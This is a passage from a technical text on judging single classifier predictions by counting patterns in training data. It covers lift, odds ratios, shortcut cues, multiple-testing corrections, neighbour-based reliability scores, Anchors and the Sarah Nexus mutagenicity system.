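If 90% of the 10,000 reviews had been positive, A's 36 out of 40 would have given a lift of 1 and a z of 0. Comparing lifts across labels is misleading because lift cannot exceed 1/p₀, which is 100 for a label that makes up 1% of the data but only 1.11 for a label that makes up 90%.

The odds ratio has no such ceiling. It divides the odds of the label among examples with the pattern by the odds among examples without it. For A, the odds with the pattern are 36 to 4, or 9. Of the other 9,960 reviews, 4,964 are positive and 4,996 negative, which gives odds of 0.99. The odds ratio is therefore about 9.1 for A, compared with about 1.6 for C. For B the calculation divides by zero, so small counts need care here too.

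The measures respond differently to a change in class balance. A occurs in 0.72% of positive reviews and 0.08% of negative ones. Suppose these rates are the same on another website, where only 10% of reviews are positive. A then occurs in as many positive reviews as negative ones, so its label share falls from 0.90 to 0.50, while its lift rises from 1.8 to 5.0. The odds ratio is still 9.1, because that measure doesn't depend on how common the labels are.

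The label share therefore applies only to data with the same class balance. Ravuru and Srivastava, for example, deliberately made the classes in their sample equal in size. A share of 0.90 in such a sample may correspond to an even chance in practice.

### Cues in multiple-choice questions

When a task requires choosing between two texts, a word that occurs in both cannot help with the choice. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, devised three measures for such tasks. In their task, the model is given a claim, a reason and two possible linking assumptions, and must choose the assumption that makes the argument work. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one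 is that they all do.

The measures for a cue word are:

- applicability, the number of questions in which the word occurs in exactly one of the two options;
- productivity, the fraction of those questions in which the option with the word is the correct one;
- coverage, the applicability divided by the total number of questions.

A cue is useful if its productivity is above 1/m, where m is the number of options. Across the whole dataset, choosing the option with "not" is possible for 64% of the questions and right for 61% of those.

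For the film reviews there is only one text per example, so productivity is the same as label share, and coverage is the support as a fraction of the data. The coverages are 0.4% for A, 0.02% for B and 9% for C, and productivity times coverage gives joint prevalence. (The word "coverage" needs checking in every paper. Ravuru and Srivastava use it for the fraction of a label's examples that contain the pattern.)

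The cues were enough to explain BERT's surprisingly good performance on this task, which at its best was 77%, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that BERT could reach 71% using only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason. They then added a copy of each question with the claim negated and the answers swapped, so that every word in the assumptions was equally common in correct and incorrect options. BERT's best score fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

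### Fixed thresholds and "biased words"

A simpler approach is to set minimums for how many examples contain the pattern and what share of them have the same label. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, call a word biased if it occurs in at least three training examples and at least 80% of them have the same label. They applied this definition to LCQMC, a Chinese dataset for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. About 27% of its 58,230 distinct words were biased, and 41% of its 238,766 training examples contained at least one biased word. The word for "handy", for example, occurred in 35 examples, 33 of which had the label for matching questions.

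Of the three review patterns, only A qualifies. B occurs too few times, and C's share is too low, even though it has the highest z.

These thresholds are easy to apply, but many words pass them by chance. If two labels are equally common, a word that occurs three times has a one-in-four chance of occurring with the same label each time. For a word that occurs five times, the chance of at least four with the same label is 37.5%. Some of the 27% must be words that passed by chance, and the thresholds don't distinguish them from "handy".

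Du and colleagues also checked whether biased words appear in explanations. They ran LIME on three test sets and looked at the four highest-scoring words. Biased words were among those four about 80% of the time on two of the test sets and 68% on the other, clearly more often than random words. Words that LIME highlights will therefore often have a high label share, so a high share is less remarkable for a highlighted word than for a word chosen at random.

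### False alarms from testing thousands of patterns

A test that wrongly flags 5% of patterns unconnected to the class causes little trouble for one pattern, but it produces about 500 false alarms across 10,000 such patterns. *ToMATO* (2025) is a multiple-choice benchmark for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel. For this benchmark and three similar ones, the paper counts the words in the answer options whose z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. The flagged share of the vocabulary ranges from 1.16% for ToMATO to 6.04% for one of the others. Chance alone would flag about 5% if all the words were common, so these figures give little reason to think that most of the flagged words have a real association.

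The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at an error rate of 0.01, so the permitted rate for each word was about 0.00000036. At that rate, a pattern in the review example needs a z of almost 5.0 to pass. Pattern A passes with 36 positive reviews out of 40, but would have failed with 35. Pattern C passes easily. A pattern that occurs only in positive reviews would need at least 25 occurrences to pass.

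Ravuru and Srivastava use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no association. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 1,000 tests and a permitted rate of 5%, it compares the smallest with 0.00005, the next with 0.0001, and so on, and keeps every pattern up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. On average, at most about 5% of the patterns it keeps are false alarms. Their p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability from the counts without the approximation behind z, so it also works for rare patterns.

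They combine this test with a minimum odds ratio and a minimum number of occurrences. This is sensible because the test removes accidental associations like B's, and the odds ratio can remove patterns like C, whose association is real but weak.

A single pattern fixed in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Looking up the ten highest-scoring words of a review, each with and without its neighbours, involves twenty or more comparisons, so the best result should meet a higher standard of evidence.

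### Counts from held-out data

Choosing patterns for their high label shares also makes those shares too high on average. Suppose 28,000 patterns each occur in 40 reviews and have no connection with the label. Two or three of them would still have at least 32 positive reviews out of 40 by chance. In new reviews, their positive shares would probably be close to one half.

Another reason to count again on held-out examples is that the model learned from the training examples, including their coincidences. If it learned to treat B as a sign of a positive review because of those two examples, looking up B in the same examples would confirm the prediction with the coincidence that caused it. Held-out examples provide separate evidence because the model did not learn from them.

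Ravuru and Srivastava divide their sample into two parts, find significant patterns in one, and count those patterns again in the other. They keep only the patterns that are also significant in the second part and have a large enough odds ratio there. They also tried the method on data about human preferences between chatbot replies. In the part of that data about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed.

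A second count can reveal that a cue is less reliable on new data than in training. In Niven and Kao's data, the productivity of the cue "not" was 0.65 in the training set, 0.62 in the validation set and 0.52 in the test set. The training figure comes from roughly 800 questions, so it is not an accident of small numbers. The sets evidently differ in how often the correct option contains "not". Anyone relying on the training count would have expected the cue to be right about two times in three, but on the test set it was right only about half the time.

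Held-out data are scarcer than training data, so the counts for rare patterns are often too small to be useful. Held-out data also usually come from the same source as the training data, in which case they repeat any quirk of that source, as with "Posting".

### Explanations that differ between labels

In work on explanations, "class-specific" can also describe an explainer that highlights different parts of the same input for different labels. This is a property of the explainer and the model, and measuring it doesn't involve the training counts. An explainer can highlight the same phrase for "positive" and for "negative" even if 90% of the training reviews with that phrase are positive.

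Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, test whether heat maps for image classifiers are specific to a class. They take an image that the network classifies correctly and make one heat map for the most probable label and another for the second most probable. They then measure what share of the top 5% of pixels the two maps have in common. A heat-map method passes if the median overlap over many images is significantly below 50% by a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This standard is lenient, since two random selections of 5% would share only about 5% of their pixels.

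They tested Grad-CAM, four of its relatives and a new method of their own, CASE, on four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. "Yes" means that the method passed:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | yes | no | no |
| AblationCAM | no | yes | no | no |
| LayerCAM | yes | yes | no | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | yes | no | yes |
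| ScoreCAM | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Even the good results for DenseNet depend on which layer's activations the methods use. When Williamson and colleagues switched from DenseNet's last convolutional layer to the normalization layer after it, only CASE and ScoreCAM still passed.

CASE removes the evidence that a label shares with its rivals. Let g be the direction in which the layer's activations would have to change to raise the label's score fastest, and let h be the average of the same directions for the three labels that the network most often confuses with it. CASE subtracts the part of g that points along h:

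g′ = g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) h

It then makes the heat map from g′. For a tiger shark, this should remove the features it shares with a great white shark and keep those that differ.

The shared features may still matter to the prediction. When Williamson and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels that each method ranked highest from images given to VGG, the network's confidence fell by an average of 0.132 with CASE, 0.154 with LayerCAM and 0.147 with ScoreCAM. So CASE's more distinctive highlights mattered less to that network's confidence. Their results cover only convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier than the transformers that many newer systems use.

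A related check for text compares the most important words for each label across a whole dataset. Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, added up each word's explanation scores over all the inputs with the same predicted label, giving more weight to words that are rare in Wikipedia. They counted how many of the top 50 for one label were also in the top 50 for another. In a dataset of news articles, "World" and "Sports" shared 20 words or word fragments under a method based on Shapley values and none under Hou and Castanon's own method, which adapts Grad-CAM to the later layers of a language model.

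The shared words included "Reuters", "AP", "Tuesday" and "yesterday", along with pieces of "LONDON" and "WASHINGTON". One would expect most of these in the opening line of a news agency report on any subject. For film reviews, one of the other methods ranked "dumb", "stupid" and "tedious" among the top 50 words for both positive and negative predictions. A method that ranks words by the size of their effect and ignores its direction could produce this result, because "stupid" also affects the prediction for a review that the model classifies as positive despite the word.

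Looking up such words in the training data can reveal some of these problems. For example, "Tuesday" presumably has a label share for "Sports" close to the base rate. But the lookup cannot find a more distinctive word that the explainer did not highlight. An explainer that gives the same highlight for every label is therefore a poor starting point, even if the counting is careful.

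## From counts to a reliability score for one prediction

The counts describe a pattern in the data, but a user wants to know how likely one particular prediction is to be correct. The simplest way to get from one to the other is to define reliability by prevalence: a prediction is reliable to the extent that the same pattern with the same label is prevalent in the training data. The number to calculate is joint prevalence, which is the pattern's frequency multiplied by its label share:

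k/N = (n/N) × (k/n)

For the three patterns in the 10,000 made-up film reviews, this gives:

| Pattern | Reviews that contain it | Of these, positive | Joint prevalence | Label share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 0.36% | 90% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.02% | 100% |
| C | 900 | 540 | 5.4% | 60% |

Joint prevalence ranks C first because 540 positive reviews contain it, even though 40% of the reviews that contain it are negative. Label share ranks B first based on two reviews. Most people would trust A the most, but it ranks second on both measures.

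The word "a" is an even clearer case. In an earlier example, it occurred in 9,900 of 10,000 reviews, half of them positive, so its joint prevalence is 49.5% for both "positive" and "negative" and doesn't help choose between them. Joint prevalence is also biased against rare labels. If a label makes up 1% of the data, its joint prevalence with any pattern can't exceed 1%, even if the pattern identifies the label perfectly.

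So a useful score has to fall when there are few matching examples and also when their labels differ. The lower end of the Wilson interval falls in both cases, and it ranks A above C and C above B. But the user can't tell from a single number which problem caused a low score.

### Too few similar examples, or too much disagreement

In *Reliability evaluation of individual predictions*, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2024) measure the two problems separately and then combine the measurements. In their motivating example, a banker's software predicts that an applicant will probably not repay a loan. If the training data contain hardly any similar applicants, the banker has a specific reason to disregard the prediction.

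They don't use highlighted patterns. Instead, they compare the whole input with its k nearest neighbours, the k training examples most similar to it across all the features (usually k = 10). To find out whether the data contain enough similar examples, they measure the distance from the new input to the farthest of these neighbours. They then calculate the same distance for every training example, and find the fraction r of those distances that are no larger than the new one. A value of r near 1 means that the new input is more isolated than almost everything in the training data. The probability that it is an outlier is

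P_o = Φ((r − μ)/σ)

Here μ is 1 minus the expected fraction of outliers in the data, σ is the uncertainty in that fraction, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. In the worked example, σ is 0.1 and experts expect 20% of the data to be outliers, so μ is 0.8. The new input is more isolated than 90% of the training examples, which gives Φ(1), or 0.84.

For disagreement, they use the entropy of the neighbours' labels. With two labels, and a fraction p of the neighbours having one of them, it is

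P_u = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 if all the neighbours have the same label and 1 if they are evenly split. Shahbazi and Asudeh then combine the two numbers in two ways:

strongRU = P_o × P_u

weakRU = P_o + P_u − P_o × P_u

High values mean the prediction is less reliable. StrongRU is high only if the input is isolated and its neighbours disagree. WeakRU is high if either is true.

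The same formulas can be tried on patterns A, B and C. P_u follows from their label shares. P_o would need a rule for when a pattern is too rare, so suppose that such a rule gives 0.1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C:

| Pattern | P_o (assumed) | P_u | strongRU | weakRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| C | 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |

WeakRU sensibly ranks A as the best supported of the three, and the P_o and P_u columns show what is wrong with B and C. StrongRU is zero for both, so using it alone would miss them. B's zero is partly an accident, because two reviews can easily agree by chance. The original method is less prone to this because it always calculates the entropy from the same number of neighbours and lets their distance vary.

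These scores are not probabilities of error. For example, A's weakRU is 0.52 even though nine out of ten of its reviews are positive. The formulas also leave out the prediction. If all ten neighbours of a review are negative, P_u is 0 whether the model predicts "negative" or "positive", although "positive" would contradict all ten. The contradiction would be visible in the label share for the predicted label, which would be 0%. Shahbazi and Asudeh left the model out deliberately, to get a property of the data that holds for any model, and they recommend using their scores alongside measures that take the model into account.

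To test the scores, they sorted predictions into bands of width 0.1 and calculated each band's accuracy or error. On census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.88 for both scores. When the task was to predict a number, higher scores went with larger errors:

| Task | Correlation of strongRU with error | Correlation of weakRU with error |
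|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Diamond prices | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Altitude of roads | 0.73 | 0.78 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look because each one compares only about ten band averages, and a band with very few predictions counts as much as a band with thousands. They show that accuracy tends to fall as the score rises, but not how well the score separates individual right and wrong predictions. The test sets for prices and incomes also had more unusual inputs than a random sample would, because Shahbazi and Asudeh moved outliers into them from the training data. Otherwise there would have been too few high scores to study, and a different way of dividing the data gave similar results. But with ordinary inputs, high scores would be rarer, so the scores would catch fewer errors.

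### Neighbours instead of patterns

Comparing whole inputs avoids most of the decisions needed to define a pattern, such as choosing a cutoff for the explanation scores or deciding whether "not" belongs with "superb". The neighbours of a lukewarm review may well be other lukewarm reviews, including some that express the same opinion in different words.

The disadvantage is that the neighbours may resemble the input in ways that did not affect the prediction. The user also gets no specific feature to question. A message from the newsgroup collection might have ten neighbours all labelled "Atheism", and the user could take some time to notice that what they share is a header line.

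*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) uses neighbouring training examples to make the prediction itself. A neural network turns every input into a short list of numbers. Each training example gets a weight of e^(−d²), where d is the distance between its list and the new input's list. The weight is 1 when the lists are identical and falls quickly with distance. The probability of a label is the total weight of the training examples with that label, divided by the total weight of all training examples.

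Suppose a review has only three neighbours with non-negligible weights, two positive ones with weights of 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative one with a weight of 0.1. The probability of "positive" is 1.7/1.8, or 94%. Another review is far from all its neighbours, which have weights of 0.009 and 0.008 (positive) and 0.001 (negative). Its probability of "positive" is also 94%, although its positive neighbours have a total weight of only 0.017. The probability is like a label share, and the total weight is like support.

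Card and colleagues therefore report a second number, called credibility, that depends on the total weight. They set aside some labelled examples and calculate the total weight behind each one's true label. The credibility of a new prediction is the fraction of these totals that are no greater than the total weight behind the prediction. A credibility of 0.02 means that only 2% of the examples had that little weight or less.

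The difference matters for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Card and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures of clothes and then gave them handwritten digits. Both an ordinary network and their own method tended to assign each digit a fairly high probability of being some item of clothing. Credibility based on total weight can reveal the problem if the network places the digits far from all the clothes. Credibility can also be low for a correct prediction. One picture of wide-legged trousers was labelled correctly but had very little total weight, because most of the trousers in the training data had narrow legs.

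Predictions made this way were almost as accurate as those of an ordinary network of the same size. The method came within 0.3 percentage points of the network on eight of nine datasets of tables, images and text, and was 1.4 points worse on the ninth. But a prediction can depend on more neighbours than fit on a screen. On a dataset of programming questions with 20 labels, the ten nearest examples alone gave the same label as the full calculation only 85% of the time.

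The results of any such method depend on how it measures similarity. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 measures by how often the most similar training example had the label that the model predicted. The average ranged from 23% to 99.6%. Comparing the raw inputs by ordinary distance gave 62%, and comparing the activations in the network's last hidden layer gave 88%. Several measures ranked the training examples in much the same order for a trained network as for an untrained one with random settings, so their rankings can't reveal much about what the trained network learned.

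Hanawa and colleagues recommend the measure that reached 99.6%, because people find it odd when the evidence for "cat" is a picture of a dog. But this measure is a poor choice for judging reliability. It compares the directions in which two examples would change the network during training. It calculates the new input's direction as if the predicted label were correct, so the search results depend on the prediction. If the search finds a cat for almost every prediction of "cat", including the wrong ones, finding a cat is hardly evidence that the prediction is right.

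### Ten stored patterns for a brain scan

Some classifiers compare parts of the input with stored parts of training images. *IMPA-Net* (Xie, Zaccagna and colleagues, 2024) does this with brain scans to distinguish high-grade tumours, which are usually aggressive, from low-grade ones, which grow slowly. During training, the network stores 50 small image patterns for each class, such as the bright margin of a high-grade tumour. For a new scan, it finds the ten stored patterns that most resemble some part of the image and predicts the class from their weighted similarities.

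Xie and colleagues counted how many of the ten patterns came from the wrong class. For scans of low-grade tumours, the average was 8.62 when the prediction was wrong and 0.34 when it was correct.

This enormous difference is mostly a consequence of how the network works. It predicts from those ten patterns, so when it calls a low-grade tumour high-grade, most of the ten will naturally be high-grade patterns. The count also uses the tumour's true class, which a doctor doesn't know when the prediction arrives. What the doctor can count is how many of the ten patterns disagree with the prediction. The same data give these averages:

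| Prediction | Disagreeing patterns when wrong | Disagreeing patterns when correct |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade | 1.38 | 0.02 |
| Low-grade | 2.09 | 0.34 |

The remaining difference could be useful. A correct prediction of "high-grade" almost never has a disagreeing pattern, so even one is a reason to look again. But averages don't show how often a prediction with one disagreeing pattern is wrong. The count also nearly measures the network's confidence, since it depends on how one-sided the vote was.

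Xie and colleagues require each pattern to be unanimous and to match the same kind of thing in the new scan, for example a tumour core with a tumour core. Some low-grade "tumour core" patterns instead matched the ventricles, which are normal fluid-filled spaces in the brain. About 81% of the correct predictions met both conditions. When they checked the 100 stored patterns, they found that 13 responded most strongly to healthy tissue or background, and removing these raised the network's accuracy from 85.6% to 92.1%. A comparable network without stored patterns reached 97.3%, so making the evidence inspectable reduced accuracy.

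### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule for one prediction. If the rule's conditions hold, changing the rest of the input almost never changes the model's answer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) described an early version in *Nothing Else Matters*. One of their anchors, for a model that predicts salaries, was that if a person has no education beyond high school, the model almost always predicts a salary of $50,000 or less, whatever the person's other features.

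Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, describe how the method, itself called Anchors, finds such a rule. It makes many altered versions z of the input x, for example by replacing words, and runs the model f on them. It judges a rule by two numbers:

precision = the probability that f(z) = f(x), among altered inputs that satisfy the rule

coverage = the probability that an altered input satisfies the rule

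The search then goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty rule, and list the conditions it could contain. Each condition keeps one feature of the input as it is.
2. Make a set of candidate rules by adding each unused condition to the current rule.
3. Estimate every candidate's precision from altered inputs.
4. If any candidate reaches the target precision, such as 95%, return the one with the greatest coverage. Otherwise, keep the candidate with the highest precision and go back to step 2.

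Each added condition makes the rule narrower, so coverage falls as precision rises. The search runs the model so many times that it can take several hours for a single input in some settings. Yu and colleagues speed up the search by storing unfinished rules from earlier inputs and adapting them to new ones. This made the search almost nine times as fast for a language model with 8 billion parameters.

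Label share and an anchor's precision are both the fraction of examples containing a pattern that have the predicted label. Label share is calculated from the true labels of real training examples, while precision is calculated from the model's own answers on artificial examples, so precision is high even when the model makes the same mistake every time.

The two numbers can be far apart. The imaginary classifier wrongly labelled "Not even a superb cast can save this film" as positive. Suppose it labels 97% of the altered sentences that still contain "superb" as positive. Anchors would then return "superb" as the rule, with a precision of 97%. In the training data, only 80% of the reviews with "superb" were positive, and only 25% of those with "not" shortly before "superb" were.

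Ribeiro and colleagues give an example with a model that answers questions about pictures. For one picture, the model answered "banana" to the question "What is the mustache made of?" The anchor was the word "What". The model answered "banana" to about 95% of questions containing that word, even when asked what the ground or the bed was made of. The rule describes the model's behaviour precisely, even though that behaviour is plainly bad.

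An anchor can still be a good starting point for a lookup because it is already a condition, so one can count the training examples that meet it and calculate their label share.

Two anchors can also contradict each other. One might predict a low salary for anyone without education beyond high school, and another a high salary for anyone with large investment income, but a person can meet both conditions. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, generated anchors for four types of model on each of three datasets, which covered salaries, loans and reoffending after prison. For every pair of anchors with different predictions, they used a logic solver to check whether any possible input satisfies both.

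Conflicts appeared in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. The share of such rule pairs in conflict ranged from 0.25%, for a random forest on the reoffending data, to 9.38%, for logistic regression on the loan data. Some conflict is expected because a rule with 95% precision allows exceptions. An input that satisfies both rules may never occur in practice, but if one does, a user could find a high-precision rule for either answer.

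Siala and colleagues suggest that better models tend to have a smaller share of conflicting anchors, but the loan data don't fit this well. Logistic regression had by far the highest share, yet its test accuracy was 83.5%, almost the same as the best model's 83.6%.

### Testing whether a score works

A formula that combines sensible ingredients may still fail to predict which answers are correct. We can check this by calculating the score for many held-out predictions, sorting them into bands by score, and measuring the accuracy in each band. Accuracy should rise with the score. If the score is meant to be a probability, it should also roughly match the accuracy, so predictions with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 should be correct about 85% of the time. Each band needs enough predictions to estimate its accuracy precisely. If 18 out of 20 are correct, the 95% Wilson interval for the band's accuracy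 runs from 0.70 to 0.97.

A score that passes this test may still be useless if the model's own confidence already contains the same information. Suppose someone divides 2,000 held-out predictions by how much support their patterns have in the training data, and also by whether the model gave its answer a probability of at least 90%:

| | High support | Low support |
|---|---|---|
| Model at least 90% confident | 950 of 1,000 correct (95%) | 190 of 200 correct (95%) |
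| Model less than 90% confident | 140 of 200 correct (70%) | 420 of 600 correct (70%) |
| All predictions | 1,090 of 1,200 correct (91%) | 610 of 800 correct (76%) |

At a given level of model confidence, accuracy is the same whether support is high or low. The bottom row shows accuracy 15 points higher when support is high only because the model was usually confident in those cases. To be worth computing, a score has to separate right answers from wrong ones among predictions with similar confidence.

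Shahbazi and Asudeh compared their scores with model confidence on one artificial dataset with three clusters of points. A point far from all three clusters can still lie clearly on one side of the model's boundaries, and the model then labels it with near certainty. WeakRU is high for such a point because there are no training examples nearby. The example shows what confidence can miss, but it doesn't show how many errors on real data the scores would catch and confidence would miss.

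The held-out data must also resemble the inputs the classifier will receive in use. For example, a score based on the word "Posting" would pass the test on newsgroup messages but fail on web pages. The same conditions apply to scores supplied with finished products, such as the confidence values in some toxicology software.

### What people do with the evidence

A good score or set of examples helps only if people use it to reject wrong predictions. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a test of whether people do this, with 11 physicians and three medical students. They looked at single heartbeats from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), along with a model's classification of each beat as normal or one of three types of irregularity.

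In one version of the interface, the participants saw the model's probability and the parts of the curve that LIME had highlighted as important. In another, they saw the 50 most similar heartbeats from the training data, how many of them had each label, and the curves themselves. A third version added an editor for changing the heartbeat, for example by stretching it, to see whether the neighbours changed. Each version had eight correct predictions and four wrong ones. The participants agreed with the model this often:

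| Prediction | Highlights | Similar examples | Similar examples and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With highlights, people agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than with correct ones. Some gave up their initial judgement and searched the curve for something to justify the model's answer. With similar examples, agreement with wrong predictions was 25 points lower than with highlights, and agreement with correct ones was no lower. The version with highlights also showed a probability, so a sign of uncertainty alone was evidently not enough.

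The study is small, and the participants varied a lot. They also often responded to a wrong prediction by asking for more information about the patient instead of rejecting it, which is probably what a doctor should do.

Seeing the examples also led some participants to question the labels. One asked why several heartbeats that looked abnormal were labelled "normal". The people who labelled the data had seen the beats before and after each one, which the model and the participants could not see. Participants would not have noticed this problem from a count alone, such as 40 normal neighbours out of 50.

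A word can be good evidence for a prediction even when the reader can't see why. In a collection of 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews of Chicago hotels, "Chicago" is one of the words that most strongly indicate a fake. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, showed eight people such reviews with a classifier's prediction and the predictive words highlighted. The words confused all eight. Many made up their own explanations, which differed from person to person and were often wrong, and others ignored the words.

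Qu and colleagues then added a short explanation to each highlighted word. They had asked language models why the words might be predictive and checked that the answers helped the models recognise fake reviews. For "Chicago", the explanation was that fake reviews often use prominent place and brand names, such as a hotel's full name, including the city. With these explanations, participants thought about writing habits instead of single words, and most accepted some explanations and rejected others. In a larger study with 220 people, those who had seen the explanations were better at spotting fake reviews without a classifier's help than those who had seen only the words.

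The explanation also shows which reviews the evidence applies to. "Chicago" is unlikely to identify fake reviews of hotels in Houston, where a fake reviewer would write "Houston" instead. Qu and colleagues trained a classifier on the Chicago reviews and tested it on reviews from Houston, New York and Los Angeles. With single words as features, it was right 74.0% of the time. Adding features that measured how well each review fitted the suggested habits raised this to 77.9%. Someone looking up the evidence for a Houston review should therefore count the training reviews that name the hotel's own city, rather than those that contain the word "Chicago".

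## A system in regulatory use: predicting mutagenicity from chemical fragments

Drug companies already judge some predictions by looking up parts of the input in the training data. The inputs are molecules, the parts are small groups of atoms, and the label is whether the molecule causes mutations.

A finished medicine can contain traces of the starting materials, intermediates and by-products from its manufacture. An impurity that reacts with DNA may cause cancer, so it has a much lower limit than other impurities. *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* (Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues, 2020) gives the default limit as 1.5 micrograms a day for a medicine taken for more than ten years. In theory, that dose adds one cancer case per 100,000 people.

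The usual laboratory test for mutagenicity is the Ames test. It uses bacteria that cannot grow without a certain nutrient. Technicians expose the bacteria to the chemical and count how many mutate so that they can grow without the nutrient. A clear increase over unexposed bacteria is a positive result. *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* (Honma, 2020) puts the test's reproducibility at 80–85%, so some of the labels a model learns from are probably wrong.

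A new drug can have hundreds of possible impurities, and a laboratory may have to make and purify each one before testing it. Since 2014 an international guideline called ICH M7 has let companies use computer predictions instead. They need two models, one that uses rules written by experts and one that learns statistically from test results. If neither gives cause for concern, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic. An expert may overrule any prediction but must explain why. The review usually ends in class 5, meaning no mutagenic concern, or class 3, meaning the company must keep the impurity below a set limit or test it.

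Lhasa Limited, a not-for-profit company in Leeds, makes a program of each kind. Derek Nexus contains the experts' rules, called structural alerts. One alert is for aromatic nitro groups, which are attached to a ring like that of benzene. Version 6.3.0 had 156 active alerts for mutations in bacteria (Langton, *Derek Nexus*, 2023). Sarah Nexus, the statistical program, works by looking up fragments.

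### Fragments as hypotheses

Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2014), in *Self organising hypothesis networks*, describe the method behind Sarah Nexus. A hypothesis is their term for a pattern, usually the presence of a certain fragment. Its coverage is the set of known chemicals that match, and the size of that set is the support. Its signal for a label y is

signal = (L × n_y − N) / ((L − 1) × N)

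Here L is the number of labels, N is the number of chemicals covered, and n_y is the number of those with label y. In earlier formulas, N was the size of the whole dataset.

Suppose 40 chemicals contain a fragment and 36 of them are mutagenic. With two labels, the signal for "mutagenic" is (2 × 36 − 40) / (1 × 40) = 0.8. The signal would be 0 if 20 of the 40 were mutagenic, and 1 if all 40 were. For two labels, the signal is twice the share of chemicals containing the fragment that have the label, minus 1.

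The formula compares the share with an even split instead of the label's overall frequency. This made little difference in 2014, because 4,152 of the 8,201 chemicals were mutagenic. But in a dataset where 30% are mutagenic, an irrelevant fragment would have a signal of about −0.4 and look like a sign of safety. Like label share, the signal doesn't reflect the amount of evidence, so Hanser and colleagues look for hypotheses with both a strong signal and wide coverage.

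To find them, they first simplified each of the 8,201 structures into units such as rings and functional groups. This kept nitro groups whole, whereas MotifExplainer's rule splits them. They then cut the simplified structures into about 20,000 fragments, kept those that occur in at least four chemicals, and used a decision tree, a standard learning method, to select the informative ones, which left 400 hypotheses.

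The commercial program has since grown mainly by adding training data. Cayley (2024), in *Sarah Nexus*, reports that version 4.0.0, released in August 2024, uses 12,678 chemicals and 378 hypotheses, 307 of them unique. Lhasa Limited updated the training data again for version 5.1.0. Its *In silico mutagenicity assessment* explains that the data now combine published results with results donated by member companies.

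### From general to specific

One hypothesis is more general than another if it covers all of the other's chemicals and at least one more. In the 2014 network, "contains an aromatic nitro group" has a strong signal for mutagenicity. A more specific hypothesis below it also requires a sulfonic acid group at a certain position on the ring. Its signal is much weaker because the acid group can suppress the nitro group's effect. In the film reviews, "superb" and "superb" shortly after "not" are related in the same way.

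Comparing coverage instead of structure makes it possible to order conditions of different kinds. A fragment and a range of fat solubility have no natural order, but one may still cover all the chemicals that the other covers. However, the order depends on the dataset, so a new batch of chemicals can change it.

The hypothesis at the top of the network covers every chemical, and the individual chemicals are at the bottom. The program works down from the top and stops at the most specific hypotheses a new molecule meets. There are often several, which is useful because a molecule can have one group that promotes mutations and another that prevents them. In the 2014 tests, predictions most often used two hypotheses, and 90% used four or fewer.

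### How the neighbours decide

The program does not use the signal itself as the prediction. For each selected hypothesis, it takes the ten covered chemicals most similar to the new molecule and calculates

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀) / 10

Each s is +1 for a mutagenic neighbour and −1 for a non-mutagenic one. Each w is the square root of the neighbour's similarity to the new molecule, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sign of S gives the hypothesis's prediction, and its size gives the confidence.

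If eight neighbours are mutagenic, each with a similarity of 0.64, and two are non-mutagenic, each with a similarity of 0.36, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, respectively. S is then (8 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.52. Ten mutagenic neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.27, would also give 0.52. A reader therefore cannot tell from S alone whether disagreement among the neighbours or their low similarity lowered it.

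A fragment may appear mostly in mutagenic chemicals across the dataset while the ten chemicals most like the new molecule are mostly harmless. In that case the system bases its prediction on those ten neighbours, not on the fragment's overall hypothesis.

The last step is an average over the hypotheses, in which each one counts in proportion to its confidence. With one hypothesis at +0.52 and another at −0.20, the result is

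(0.52 × 0.52 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.52 + 0.20) = 0.32

The program would call this molecule mutagenic with a raw confidence of 0.32. If the molecule is already in the dataset, the program gives the recorded test result with a confidence of 1.

### How confidence tracked accuracy

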